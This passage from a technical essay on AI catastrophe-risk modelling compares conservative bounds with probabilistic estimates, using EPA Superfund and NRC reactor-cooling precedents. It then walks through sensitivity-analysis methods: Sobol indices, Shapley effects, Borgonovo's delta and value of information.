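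*Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) compared risk estimates based on EPA's default values with simulations for 16 combinations of contaminant and route, such as drinking groundwater or breathing dust. The default estimate ranged from 0.7 to 7.2 times the simulated 95th percentile, and was within a factor of two of it in 13 of the 16 cases. For cancer risks from groundwater, the ratio was between 1.3 and 1.8. Most of the variation in those risks came from how long people stay in one home, so the other cautious values added little.

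The highest ratio, 7.2, was for adults swallowing soil with a contaminant that does not cause cancer. The default estimate was about four times the largest value in the simulation. Compounding alone cannot cause this, because multiplying input values the simulation allows gives a result it also allows. EPA assumed that adults swallow 100 mg of soil a day and that all of it is contaminated, while the simulation allowed at most 50 mg, with at most half contaminated. Each default was twice the simulation's maximum, which explains the factor of four. So the comparison partly measures a disagreement about how much contaminated soil adults swallow, and the simulation's limits could be wrong.

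Most of the spread in these studies comes from variation between people, whereas in the four-stage example all of it comes from lack of knowledge. Compounding works the same way in both, but the Superfund analysts had surveys of house moves and body weights to check against, while an AI analyst has mainly the experts' intervals.

EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* (1997) allowed simulation but did not require it. Under the policy, an assessor starts with a simple calculation and moves to a probabilistic one if the decision needs it. A probabilistic assessment must meet eight conditions, including that the assessor give enough information for others to reproduce the result, account for correlations between inputs, discuss whether the tail of the result is numerically stable, and report the single-value calculation alongside where possible. EPA excluded the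 dose-response step for human health, which estimates how much harm a given dose does, until it had studied the matter further. An assessor could therefore use a distribution for how much soil a child eats, but still had to multiply it by a single figure for how toxic the soil is.

### The prescribed pessimism of Appendix K

Nuclear regulators faced the same choice, but with a physical model rather than a chain of probabilities. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency system has to inject new water before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, get too hot. According to its guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a calculation showing that the cladding stays at or below 2,200°F (about 1,204°C).

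For years the rules allowed only one way to do this calculation. An appendix to the regulations lists the assumptions, and it is still in force. According to eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the government's online text, the analyst must assume among other things that:

- the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring power;
- fission products give off 1.2 times the heat in a draft standard of 1971;
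- hot cladding reacts with steam at the rate given by an equation of 1962, and never runs short of steam;
- in pressurised-water reactors, emergency water injected early in certain breaks is lost;
- the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has also happened.

An NRC staff paper counts about 40 required and acceptable features. Some are realistic, such as the treatment of friction in the pipes. For others, nobody could say in advance which direction was pessimistic. Faster flow from the break does not always produce the hottest cladding, so the analyst has to try at least three discharge coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0, and keep going lower while the peak temperature is still rising. AI risk models have the same difficulty. If a large number of attempts would come mostly from amateurs, a bound that combines many attempts with a high success rate describes a world that no expert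 expects.

Engineers knew the result was too high, but not by how much. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a study at the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering, called the licensing model unsuitable for showing what would actually happen in an accident and said that no quantitative assessment of the model's conservatism was available. The company ran a second calculation that relaxed the main pessimistic assumptions.

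### The 1988 rule

In September 1988 the NRC allowed reactor owners to use a realistic model instead of Appendix K, provided that they quantified its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. In practice the NRC's staff accept a probability of 95%. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that years of research had shown real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. It also justified the change on safety grounds, because an inaccurate picture of the accident could lead to worse emergency systems and operating procedures.

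Part of the problem was that the pessimistic calculation focused attention on the largest pipe break, which gives the highest temperatures, even though smaller breaks are more probable. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC had already asked the industry for more realistic models of small breaks. The NRC considered large breaks so improbable that the choice between the two methods had little effect on the risk to the public.

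Commissioner James Asselstine asked whether the new rule should add an explicit margin of conservatism. The NRC declined, because the uncertainty analysis already contained a margin and a second one would defeat the purpose of a realistic calculation. Seventeen of the 21 commenters who addressed the future of Appendix K wanted owners to be free to use it indefinitely, and the NRC agreed.

The 1988 rule also deals with errors in a way that AI developers could copy. Owners must report any change or correction that moves the calculated peak temperature by 50°F or more in either direction. If there are several, they add up the sizes and ignore the signs, so that errors of +200°F and −200°F don't cancel and go unreported. Some companies had asked to report only the errors that made the reactor look too safe, but the NRC refused because a large error in any direction raises doubts about the whole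 model. If an AI developer found that its estimate of attempts was five times too high and its estimate of success five times too low, the risk it reported would stay the same, but outsiders would have good reason to want to know about both errors.

The margin released by the change is clearest in reactor power, because a plant with cooler calculated cladding can run at higher power. The NRC's discussion of the rule considered a power increase of 5%, and its staff judged the added risk negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much radioactive material a meltdown would release. A later change within Appendix K itself released a smaller margin. Travers (1999), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K*, proposed relaxing the assumption of 102% power, and NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) made the reduction an option for existing plants. An owner who can show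 that the plant measures its power to within 0.5% may assume 100.5%, so better evidence about this one input leaves room for about 1.5% more output.

### The CSAU method

To show that a realistic calculation with quantified uncertainty was feasible, the NRC developed a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU). A "code" here is a computer program that simulates the reactor. CSAU has fourteen steps:

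1. Specify the accident scenario.
2. Choose the plant.
3. List the physical processes involved and rank them by their effect on the result.
4. Choose a version of the code and freeze it, so that nobody changes it during the study.
5. Assemble complete documentation of that version.
6. Check that the code can represent the highly ranked processes.
7. Choose the experiments to test it against.
8. Decide how finely to divide the plant into cells for the calculation.
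9. Measure the code's errors against those experiments.
10. Estimate how the errors change between a small test rig and a full-sized reactor.
11. Determine the effect of uncertainty about the reactor's own condition, such as its power and the age of its fuel.
12. Run the code with the important inputs varied.
13. Combine the errors and uncertainties into a distribution for the peak temperature.
14. State the total uncertainty, with an added margin for anything the analysis could not quantify.

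Only the last four steps resemble the simulation of the four-stage example. Most of the work comes earlier, in establishing that the model is good enough to justify computing its uncertainty. Step 10 has an obvious counterpart in AI. A red team that attacks safeguards for two weeks is like a small test rig, because real attackers may have more time, more people or better tools. The reactor engineers could compare rigs of several sizes and look for a trend, but AI developers can rarely make the equivalent comparison.

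An NRC advisory committee and a second review group were generally favourable to CSAU. But according to the Federal Register notice, the demonstration was incomplete when the rule came out, and some reviewers questioned whether anyone could finish it successfully. The NRC went ahead because it wanted its own method for auditing the companies' calculations. It said twenty years of experience had shown that independent analysis with independent methods was the most effective kind of review.

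### Fifty-nine runs

One run of a reactor code could take many hours, so 10,000 runs were infeasible. The first CSAU studies fitted a simple formula to a limited number of runs and sampled from the formula. This method works for a few inputs but becomes laborious for more. Later analysts used a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

Suppose the analyst draws all the inputs at random and runs the model once. The chance that the result falls below the true 95th percentile is 0.95, by definition. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So with 59 runs,

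1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.95

and the analyst can be 95% confident that the largest result is above the true 95th percentile. With 58 runs the confidence is just under 95%. The number of inputs does not matter, and neither do the shapes of their distributions.

Wilks's formula tends to overestimate the percentile. In the illustrative example, the largest of 59 runs has a median of 9.7 × 10⁻³, which is 3.5 times the true 95th percentile. Taking the second-largest of 93 runs gives the same 95% confidence with a lower median of 6.9 × 10⁻³. If a model only multiplies four numbers, we can run it 10,000 times and estimate the percentile directly. Wilks's formula is useful for AI risk when one stage is slow to run, such as a detailed simulation of an epidemic.

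The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it fails if the input distributions are wrong. It also fails if the analyst repeats the exercise until the answer is acceptable. Doing two sets of 59 runs and reporting the lower maximum raises the chance of reporting a figure below the 95th percentile from about 5% to about 9.5%. The analyst should therefore fix the number of runs and the random seed before seeing any results.

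### A best estimate needs an acceptance rule

Suppose a regulator allows at most one catastrophe in 1,000 years, or 1.0 × 10⁻³ a year. For most purposes, a conservative bound below this limit is enough to show that the risk is acceptable. A distribution can extend to both sides of the limit, in which case someone has to decide what probability of exceeding it is acceptable.

| What must be below the limit (illustrative example) | Value per year | Result |
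|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes |
| Mean | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Passes |
| 95th percentile | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | Fails |
| Bound with all inputs at their 95th percentiles | 6.0 × 10⁻² | Fails |

The same developer with the same evidence passes two of the tests and fails the other two, so the regulator has to choose the test before anyone runs the model. The median is a poor choice, for the reasons in the previous section. A test on the mean limits expected harm. A test on the 95th percentile is stricter when knowledge is poor, which gives the developer a reason to improve it. The developer in the example would have to reduce the frequency of catastrophes by a factor of 2.8 to pass that test without learning anything new.

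However, the percentile test can miss a small chance of frequent catastrophes. A hazard with a 4% chance of causing one catastrophe every year and a 96% chance of causing none has a 95th percentile of zero, so it passes. Yet its mean is 0.04 a year, 40 times the limit. A regulator worried about catastrophes would do well to require both the percentile and mean tests. The earlier example would then fail on the percentile, and with a correlation of 0.3 between the inputs it would also fail on the mean, at 4.0 × 10⁻³.

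The limit may also need to change with the method. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 0.06 a year for conservative bounds, which the example would just meet. If developers then reported means against the same limit, the true risk could rise 78-fold before any developer exceeded it. The NRC kept its 2,200°F limit when it changed the method in 1988, and so deliberately let plants use the spare margin, but it had years of experiments showing that the margin existed.

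### Where AI developers stand

AI developers have so far relied mainly on a kind of conservative bound on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in an area such as biology or cyber security if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI launched as High in cyber security, again as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

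In August 2026, OpenAI applied the approach to a higher capability level, Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

These designations make sense for a decision that cannot wait, because they require no probabilities and put the burden of proof on whoever wants weaker safeguards. A designation tells the developer that safeguards are necessary, but it bounds only one input, so working out how good the safeguards have to be takes the rest of the risk model. Suppose the developer in the illustrative example cannot rule out that attempts succeed 10% of the time, the top of the interval, and assumes that they do. If the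 other inputs keep their distributions, the mean frequency rises from 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻³ a year. To bring it back under one in 1,000 years by improving safeguards alone, the developer would have to lower the safeguards' mean failure rate from 7.1% to 3.0%.

Developers usually describe the remaining risk in words rather than numbers. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, for example, Anthropic rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. The reasoning behind such a rating can be careful, but "very low" may mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, and nobody can compare it with a numerical limit. The order-of-magnitude bands of Wisakanto and colleagues help somewhat, because each label has stated odds. They liken the bands to probability bounds analysis, so an assessor who can't defend a distribution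 can still give a range.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves this choice open. Touzet and colleagues note that companies that sign the code are expected to model systemic risks. Signatories are also expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as a qualitative score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Their decisions about whether a risk is acceptable have to include a safety margin that reflects the limits of their evaluations and safeguards. A signatory can therefore comply by using a qualitative label and an unquantified margin, and the risks from two companies that both report "moderate" risk may differ by a factor of 100.

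### When to keep a bound

The argument for bounds is strongest when little is known. An expert who has no basis for specifying a distribution may still be sure that a number is below some value, which is all a bound requires. EPA's decision to leave dose-response out of its 1997 policy fits this view. Bounds are also easier to check. Poulter points out that anyone with a hand calculator can partly verify a single-value estimate, while a simulation can hide its assumptions in a large volume of output. In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators combine best-estimate analysis with pass-or-fail tests under pessimistic conditions.

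A second reason is that the estimator may have a stake in the result. Poulter writes that companies facing clean-up costs welcomed Monte Carlo methods partly because they could avoid compounding cautious values. An analyst with such a stake can be slightly optimistic at many points in a simulation. If the developer in the example lowered each of its four distributions by 30%, no single change would look unreasonable, but the risk would fall to about a quarter of its former value.

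But lowering each of the four pessimistic values by 30% also cuts a conservative bound to about a quarter of its original value. Appendix K restrained reactor owners because the NRC prescribed the values, whereas an AI developer that calls its own assumptions conservative is under no such restraint. The remedy is to have a regulator prescribe the most contested inputs, or an outside panel supply them, instead of the developer. This works equally well whether the inputs are single values or distributions. A second team with its own model, which the NRC insisted on, also helps. Even a pessimistic value for every input doesn't guarantee a true upper bound, because the model may omit a path to catastrophe.

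Too much pessimism also causes problems. The UK Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* says that conservatism is required when analysing the accidents a plant is designed to survive, but that over-conservatism is relatively common. Its symptoms include safety cases that are larger and more complex than expected, and long lists of shortfalls at one site that a similar or more hazardous site does not have. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by spending months strengthening safeguards against the attack with the most pessimistic assumptions while giving less attention to a likelier one.

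For most AI risk models, it makes sense to follow the order in EPA's policy and compute the bound first, which takes an afternoon. If the bound meets the limit, and a reviewer agrees that the values are pessimistic and that no important path is missing, a simulation is unlikely to change the decision. The illustrative bound of 0.06 a year would meet a limit of one catastrophe in ten years. It exceeds a limit of one in 1,000 years by a factor of 60, and in that case only the distribution can show whether the risk is really too high. If one input is still too poorly understood for a distribution, the analyst can fix it at a pessimistic value, simulate the others, and state the result as conditional: "if there are ten serious attempts a year, the expected frequency is 2.9 × 10⁻³". That is nearly four times the example's unconditional mean, and stating the condition lets a reader judge whether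 ten attempts a year is plausible.

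## Ranking the inputs by how much they matter

After computing a risk, an analyst usually wants to know which input to research next. In the four-stage example, whose numbers are all illustrative, the 90% interval spans a factor of 760, and there may be time to research only one of the four inputs. Sensitivity analysis divides the uncertainty in a result among the inputs that cause it. There are several methods for doing this, and in the same model the number of attempts accounts for 11% of the uncertainty under one method and 48% under another.

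### One input at a time

The simplest method is to move one input at a time to the low and high ends of its range while holding the others at their central values. A tornado chart shows the results as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

| Input moved across its 90% interval (illustrative) | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
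| Safeguards | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Success | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Containment | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The order of the bars is right for this model, because doubling any input doubles the result whatever the other inputs are. But the bars cover too small a range. The longest ends at one catastrophe in 1,000 years, while 13% of the simulated frequencies are higher and contribute 81% of the mean. These mostly come from runs in which several inputs are high together, which this method leaves out. Raising attempts to 10 a year adds 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ to the result, and raising the safeguards' failure rate to 20% adds 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. Raising both adds 3.9 × 10⁻³, more than three times the sum of the separate increases, and the excess is due to the interaction between the two inputs.

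In other models, even the order of the bars can be wrong. Suppose a model has two filters, each of which stops every attack when it works, and both work at the central values. Switching off only one changes nothing, so both bars have zero length, even though switching off both would let every attack through.

In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) collected the 20 most-cited papers on sensitivity analysis in each of 19 subject areas, all from 2012 to 2017. Of the 280 papers they kept, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% varied the inputs together, and 25% were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis. The abstract instead says 42% varied one input at a time. That figure matches the counts by subject in the 2017 preprint of the same title, which leave out the unclear cases and count a paper once for every subject it belongs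 to. Varying one input at a time is adequate for linear models, but only 7% of the models were clearly linear.

Saltelli helped develop some of the methods the survey recommends, but the geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis doesn't depend on who makes it. If the possible inputs fill a cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the sphere that fits inside the cube. With ten inputs, that sphere has 0.25% of the cube's volume. The survey also found that medical papers often present a tornado chart alongside a full Monte Carlo simulation. An analyst who has stored 10,000 rows of inputs and results from such a simulation can improve on the tornado chart with little extra work.

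### Dividing up the variance

Suppose someone could tell the analyst the true value of one input, Xᵢ. The variance of the result Y would then usually be smaller, by an amount that depends on the value. Averaging over all the values Xᵢ might have gives E[V(Y|Xᵢ)], the variance that remains on average. By the definition of variance,

E[V(Y|Xᵢ)] = E[Y²] − E[E[Y|Xᵢ]²]

V(E[Y|Xᵢ]) = E[E[Y|Xᵢ]²] − E[Y]²

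and adding the two lines gives

V(Y) = V(E[Y|Xᵢ]) + E[V(Y|Xᵢ)]

So V(E[Y|Xᵢ]) is the amount by which learning Xᵢ reduces the variance on average. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, a guide to their software package for these calculations, describe a way to picture it. Plot the results against the input, cut the plot into narrow vertical bins, and mark the mean of each bin. The variance of those means is V(E[Y|Xᵢ]), and dividing it by the total gives the first-order Sobol index:

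Sᵢ = V(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / V(Y)

The total-effect Sobol index starts from the opposite case, in which someone reveals every input except Xᵢ. It is the share of the variance that then remains on average:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y|all but Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

If the inputs are independent, the variance splits into one part for each input, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. Sᵢ is the share of the variance due to Xᵢ alone, and Tᵢ adds the shares due to every interaction involving Xᵢ. The number of parts grows from 15 with four inputs to 1,023 with ten, so analysts rarely compute them all.

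For a product, the whole split takes a few lines of algebra. Write each input as its mean times (1 + Dᵢ), where Dᵢ has a mean of zero. For a lognormal input, the variance of Dᵢ is

cᵢ = exp(σᵢ²) − 1

which is 6.10 for attempts, 1.03 for the safeguards, 1.60 for success and 0.56 for containment. The result divided by its mean is

(1 + D₁)(1 + D₂)(1 + D₃)(1 + D₄)

Multiplying this out gives the number 1 and fifteen terms such as D₁, D₁D₂ and D₁D₂D₃. These terms are uncorrelated because the Dᵢ are independent and average zero, so their variances add, and the variance of D₁D₂ is c₁ × c₂. The total is (1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)(1 + c₃)(1 + c₄) − 1 = 57.8. For attempts, the indices are therefore

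S = 6.10 / 57.8 = 0.11

T = 6.10 × 2.03 × 2.60 × 1.56 / 57.8 = 0.87

| Share of the variance (illustrative) | Attempts | Safeguards | Success | Containment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total-effect index | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 2.38 |
| Share for the logarithm of the result | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices account for only 16% of the variance, and the other 84% is interaction: 39% between pairs of inputs, 35% among groups of three and 10% among all four. The total effects add up to more than 1 because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both. (These values ignore the rule that sets impossible probabilities to 1, which lowers the variance by about 3%.)

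The number of attempts a year is the most uncertain input, but its first-order index of 0.11 makes it look unimportant. Learning that there is one attempt a year would remove 98% of the variance. Learning that there are ten would raise the variance by 78%, because every other uncertainty would then be multiplied by ten. Such increases are rare, but they are large enough to bring the average reduction down to 11%.

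Analysts use the first-order index to decide which input to research and the total effect to decide which inputs they can fix. An input with a total effect near zero can stay at its central value without changing the spread. None of the four inputs in the example has a total effect that low, and an analyst who fixed containment because its first-order index is 0.01 would lose 37% of the variance.

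### Frequencies or their logarithms

The last row of the table uses the logarithm of the result. On that scale the inputs add, so there are no interactions and the first-order and total-effect indices are equal. Each input's share is σᵢ² divided by the total log variance, 4.07.

Both scales are correct, but they suit different questions. The logarithm is the right scale for explaining why we don't know whether the event happens once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000, because it treats every factor of ten alike. Attempts account for 48% of that uncertainty. The variance of the frequency itself comes almost entirely from the highest frequencies, so its indices describe how the worst cases arise, which in the example happens only when several inputs are high at once. Analysts should say which scale an index is for when they report it.

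*Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis of groundwater* (2015), a study of how long groundwater takes to leave a layered rock formation, says that taking the logarithm of the output changes the Sobol indices, but that the same inputs should be important on both scales. In the four-stage example, the inputs rank in the same order on both scales, but their shares of the variance differ.

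On either scale, the ranking depends on the experts' intervals. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) argues that the indices are useful only if they are robust to errors in the assumed distributions. Suppose the safeguards experts' 90% interval contains the truth only 60% of the time, as in the earlier correction for attempts. Correcting for this raises the safeguards' σ from 0.84 to 1.65 and their share of the log variance from 17% to 45%, ahead of attempts at 32%. An overconfident panel can therefore make its own input look as if it needs no further research.

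### Estimating the indices from a simulation

Most models have no exact answer. The direct approach would fix one input, simulate all the others, and repeat this for many values of that input, which takes about N² runs. A cheaper scheme, which *A Predictive Discrete-Continuum Multiscale Model of Plasticity With Quantified Uncertainty* (2020) describes for a model of metal deformation, needs N(k + 2) runs for all k inputs together:

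1. Draw two separate tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this table Aᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables.
4. Compare the results row by row, using the formulas below.

The earlier run had 1.53 attempts, a 3.21% chance that the safeguards fail, a 7.43% chance of success and a 9.51% chance that the response fails, and its result was 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the same row of table B has an 8% chance that the safeguards fail, the mixed table gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. Only that input has changed, so the difference is its effect at one randomly chosen setting of the other inputs.

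With f(A)ⱼ as the result for row j of table A, a good pair of estimators is

Tᵢ = Σ [f(A)ⱼ − f(Aᵢ)ⱼ]² / (2N × V(Y))

Sᵢ = Σ f(B)ⱼ × [f(Aᵢ)ⱼ − f(A)ⱼ] / (N × V(Y))

Jansen's formula for Tᵢ works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance. Rows of A and Aᵢ differ only in input i, so the formula gives the variance that remains when all the other inputs are known. The formula for Sᵢ uses the fact that rows of B and Aᵢ share only input i. Their results are therefore correlated only through that input, while the results from A and B are uncorrelated.

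*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight formulas for the total effect on thousands of randomly generated models, with 3 to 100 inputs and at most about 1,000 runs each. Jansen's formula was among the best at both ranking the inputs and estimating the indices. The median correlation between its ranking and the true one was about 0.9, against about 0.35 for three of the other formulas. Those three also returned impossible values, below 0 or above 1, in some tests. The "true" values came from Jansen's formula with a larger sample, which may favour it slightly, but the gap is wide. The best formulas did worse when the inputs had skewed distributions, as inputs to AI risk models usually do.

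There is less agreement on which formula to use for the first-order index. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) reports that the formula above is accurate when the index is small, as all four are in the example. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), a model of infection risk, uses a Jansen formula for both indices because it is more stable in strongly nonlinear models. With either formula, the estimated total effect can come out below the first-order index, although the true total effect cannot be lower when the inputs are independent. If that happens, or if an index comes out clearly negative, the simulation needs more runs. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) recommends plotting the indices against the number of runs and resampling the rows to get an interval for each index.

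According to *Asymptotic normality and efficiency of two Sobol index estimators* (2013), analysts typically need about 1,000 runs per input. The four-stage example would therefore get 4,000 runs, which is far too few on the raw scale. Half of the average squared frequency comes from values so high that they occur about once in 37,000 runs. A simulation of 10,000 runs has a 76% chance of containing none of them, and if one turns up, it dominates every index. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated variance is 35 times the variance, and reducing it to 10% of the variance would take about 1.2 billion runs. On the log scale, 10,000 runs give a standard error of 1.4% of the variance.

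For a heavy-tailed result, it is therefore best to estimate the indices for its logarithm. If the model is a plain product of independent inputs, the formula with the cᵢ gives the raw indices from just the mean and variance of each input. Otherwise the analyst should report raw indices only if they agree across repeated simulations.

If the model is slow or belongs to another team, the analyst may have only the stored rows of an ordinary simulation. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models that value flexible investments, lists several recent ways to compute the indices from such rows. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank-based method, in which the analyst sorts the rows by the input of interest, multiplies each row's result by the next row's, and averages the products. Neighbouring rows have nearly the same value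 of that input and unrelated values of the others, so this average minus the squared mean of the results estimates V(E[Y|Xᵢ]). The method works well with small samples and gives first-order indices for every input from one set of runs.

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) instead fits a fast statistical approximation to the stored rows. To find the effect of one input, it fixes that input at a value, averages the approximation's predictions over all the stored values of the other inputs, and repeats this across the fixed input's range. The variance of those averages estimates the numerator of the first-order index. This estimate can be no more accurate than the approximation, which will be least reliable in the tail, where there are few samples.

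### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

The two-table scheme assumes independent inputs. If experts may have underestimated AI capabilities at every stage, the number of attempts and the success rate tend to be high together, and a mixed table would combine attempts from one possible world with a success rate from another. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that dependent inputs also leave no unique way to split the variance, so an index is no longer the percentage that its input explains.

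The example shows how far the indices can go wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of every pair of inputs, the indices for the log frequency are:

| Log frequency, correlation 0.3 (illustrative) | Attempts | Safeguards | Success | Containment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 1.87 |
| Total-effect index | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
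| Shapley effect | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices add up to 187% because learning one input now also reveals something about the other three. The "total" effects are smaller than the first-order indices, since anyone who knows three of the inputs can partly guess the fourth.

Shapley effects avoid this problem by using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. If we learn the inputs one at a time, we can credit each with the extra variance it explains. If attempts come first, they explain 62% and the safeguards then add 18%. If the safeguards come first, they explain 42% and attempts add 39%. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders (24 for four inputs). The effects are never negative and add up to 1. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show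 that Shapley effects divide the contributions of both correlation and interaction within a group of inputs among its members.

Shapley effects are also useful for independent inputs because they divide the effects of interactions among the inputs. For the raw frequency in the example, without correlation, they are 0.41 for attempts, 0.20 for the safeguards, 0.25 for success and 0.13 for containment. These figures are easier to explain to a decision maker than first-order indices, which leave 84% of the variance unassigned, or total effects, which add up to 238% of it.

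Shapley effects are harder to compute. The number of groups of inputs doubles with every input added, and for each group the simulation has to draw the remaining inputs given the ones already known. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, point out that these draws are difficult when a model draws its inputs in a natural order. For example, it is easy to draw the number of attempts given a level of AI capability, but the Shapley calculation also needs the capability given the number of attempts, which is harder to draw. Their method draws such values with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches the right distribution through a long series of small random steps. It couples pairs of these series so that stopping them early does not bias the answer.

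Another drawback is that an input can have a positive Shapley effect without affecting the result. For example, a benchmark score that is not in the formula would have a positive Shapley effect if it were correlated with the success rate. That may be acceptable if the aim is to find something worth measuring, but it is misleading as an account of what causes catastrophes.

If the analyst can name the common cause, the shared parent described earlier is a simpler solution. The inputs are then C (how far AI capabilities exceed what the experts expected) and a separate error for each of the four stages. These five inputs are independent, so ordinary Sobol indices apply. C accounts for 61% of the variance in the log frequency, and the separate errors account for 19% (attempts), 7% (safeguards), 9% (success) and 4% (containment). The best research project is therefore to forecast AI capabilities,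 which are not listed in the Shapley table.

### Comparing whole distributions

Variance is a poor summary of a result with a long tail, and every method so far depends on it. Borgonovo's delta compares the whole distribution of the result before and after someone learns the input:

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y|Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the density of the result, f(y|Xᵢ) is its density once Xᵢ is known, and the expectation is an average over the possible values of Xᵢ. Half the area between two density curves is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. Delta is therefore 0 if learning the input would not change the distribution of the result, and close to 1 if it would nearly determine the result.

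In the example, the deltas are 0.30 for attempts, 0.15 for the safeguards, 0.18 for success and 0.11 for containment. Learning the number of attempts would therefore move 30% of the probability on average. Taking the logarithm of the frequency does not change how much probability has to move, so the deltas stay the same. This is delta's main advantage for heavy-tailed risks.

Sources disagree about whether delta requires independent inputs. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) lists independence as an assumption, while *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019) says that delta works without it. Delta's definition supports the second view because it involves only the joint distribution of one input and the result. But when inputs are correlated, an input's delta also includes what learning that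 input reveals about the others. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Shapley values for dividing the variance fairly among correlated inputs. The published analysis of nine AI-assisted cyber attacks, discussed in the next section, reports both delta and Shapley values.

Delta does not show whether the probability moves to higher or lower frequencies, and it gives equal weight to a shift from once in a million years to once in 100,000 years and a shift from once in 100 years to once in ten. *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent sensitivity measures for reliability analysis* (2019) describes a version for engineers who care only about whether the result exceeds a threshold. This version replaces the result with a yes-or-no variable, so it measures how much learning an input's value would change the probability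 of exceeding the threshold.

### The value of learning an input

None of these measures takes account of what anyone will do with the answer. Value of information is the expected gain to a decision from learning an input before deciding. For one input it is

VOIᵢ = E[ max over d of E[u(d)|Xᵢ] ] − max over d of E[u(d)]

where d is the decision and u(d) is how good its outcome is. The second term is the value of the best choice on present knowledge. The first is the average value of choosing after learning Xᵢ. The difference cannot be negative, because the decision maker can always ignore the information. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) traces the idea to work by Ronald Howard in 1966. Medical researchers use it most, and *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) is a recent proposal to choose research projects with it.

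In the example, suppose a developer must either proceed with a deployment or stop it, and the benefits of proceeding justify a risk of at most one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Proceeding is worth 10⁻³ − λ, where λ is the yearly frequency of catastrophe, and stopping is worth zero. The mean of λ is 7.7 × 10⁻⁴, so on present knowledge the developer should proceed.

Suppose the developer could learn the true annual number of attempts before deciding whether to stop. Each attempt per year adds 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to the expected frequency, so the developer should stop if there are more than 3.5 a year, which has a 19% probability. With ten attempts, the expected frequency would be 2.9 × 10⁻³, and stopping would avoid a net loss of 1.9 × 10⁻³. The average saving over the whole distribution is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

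For lognormal inputs there is an exact formula. If M is the mean frequency, L the limit and Φ the cumulative normal distribution,

VOIᵢ = M × Φ(d₁) − L × Φ(d₂)

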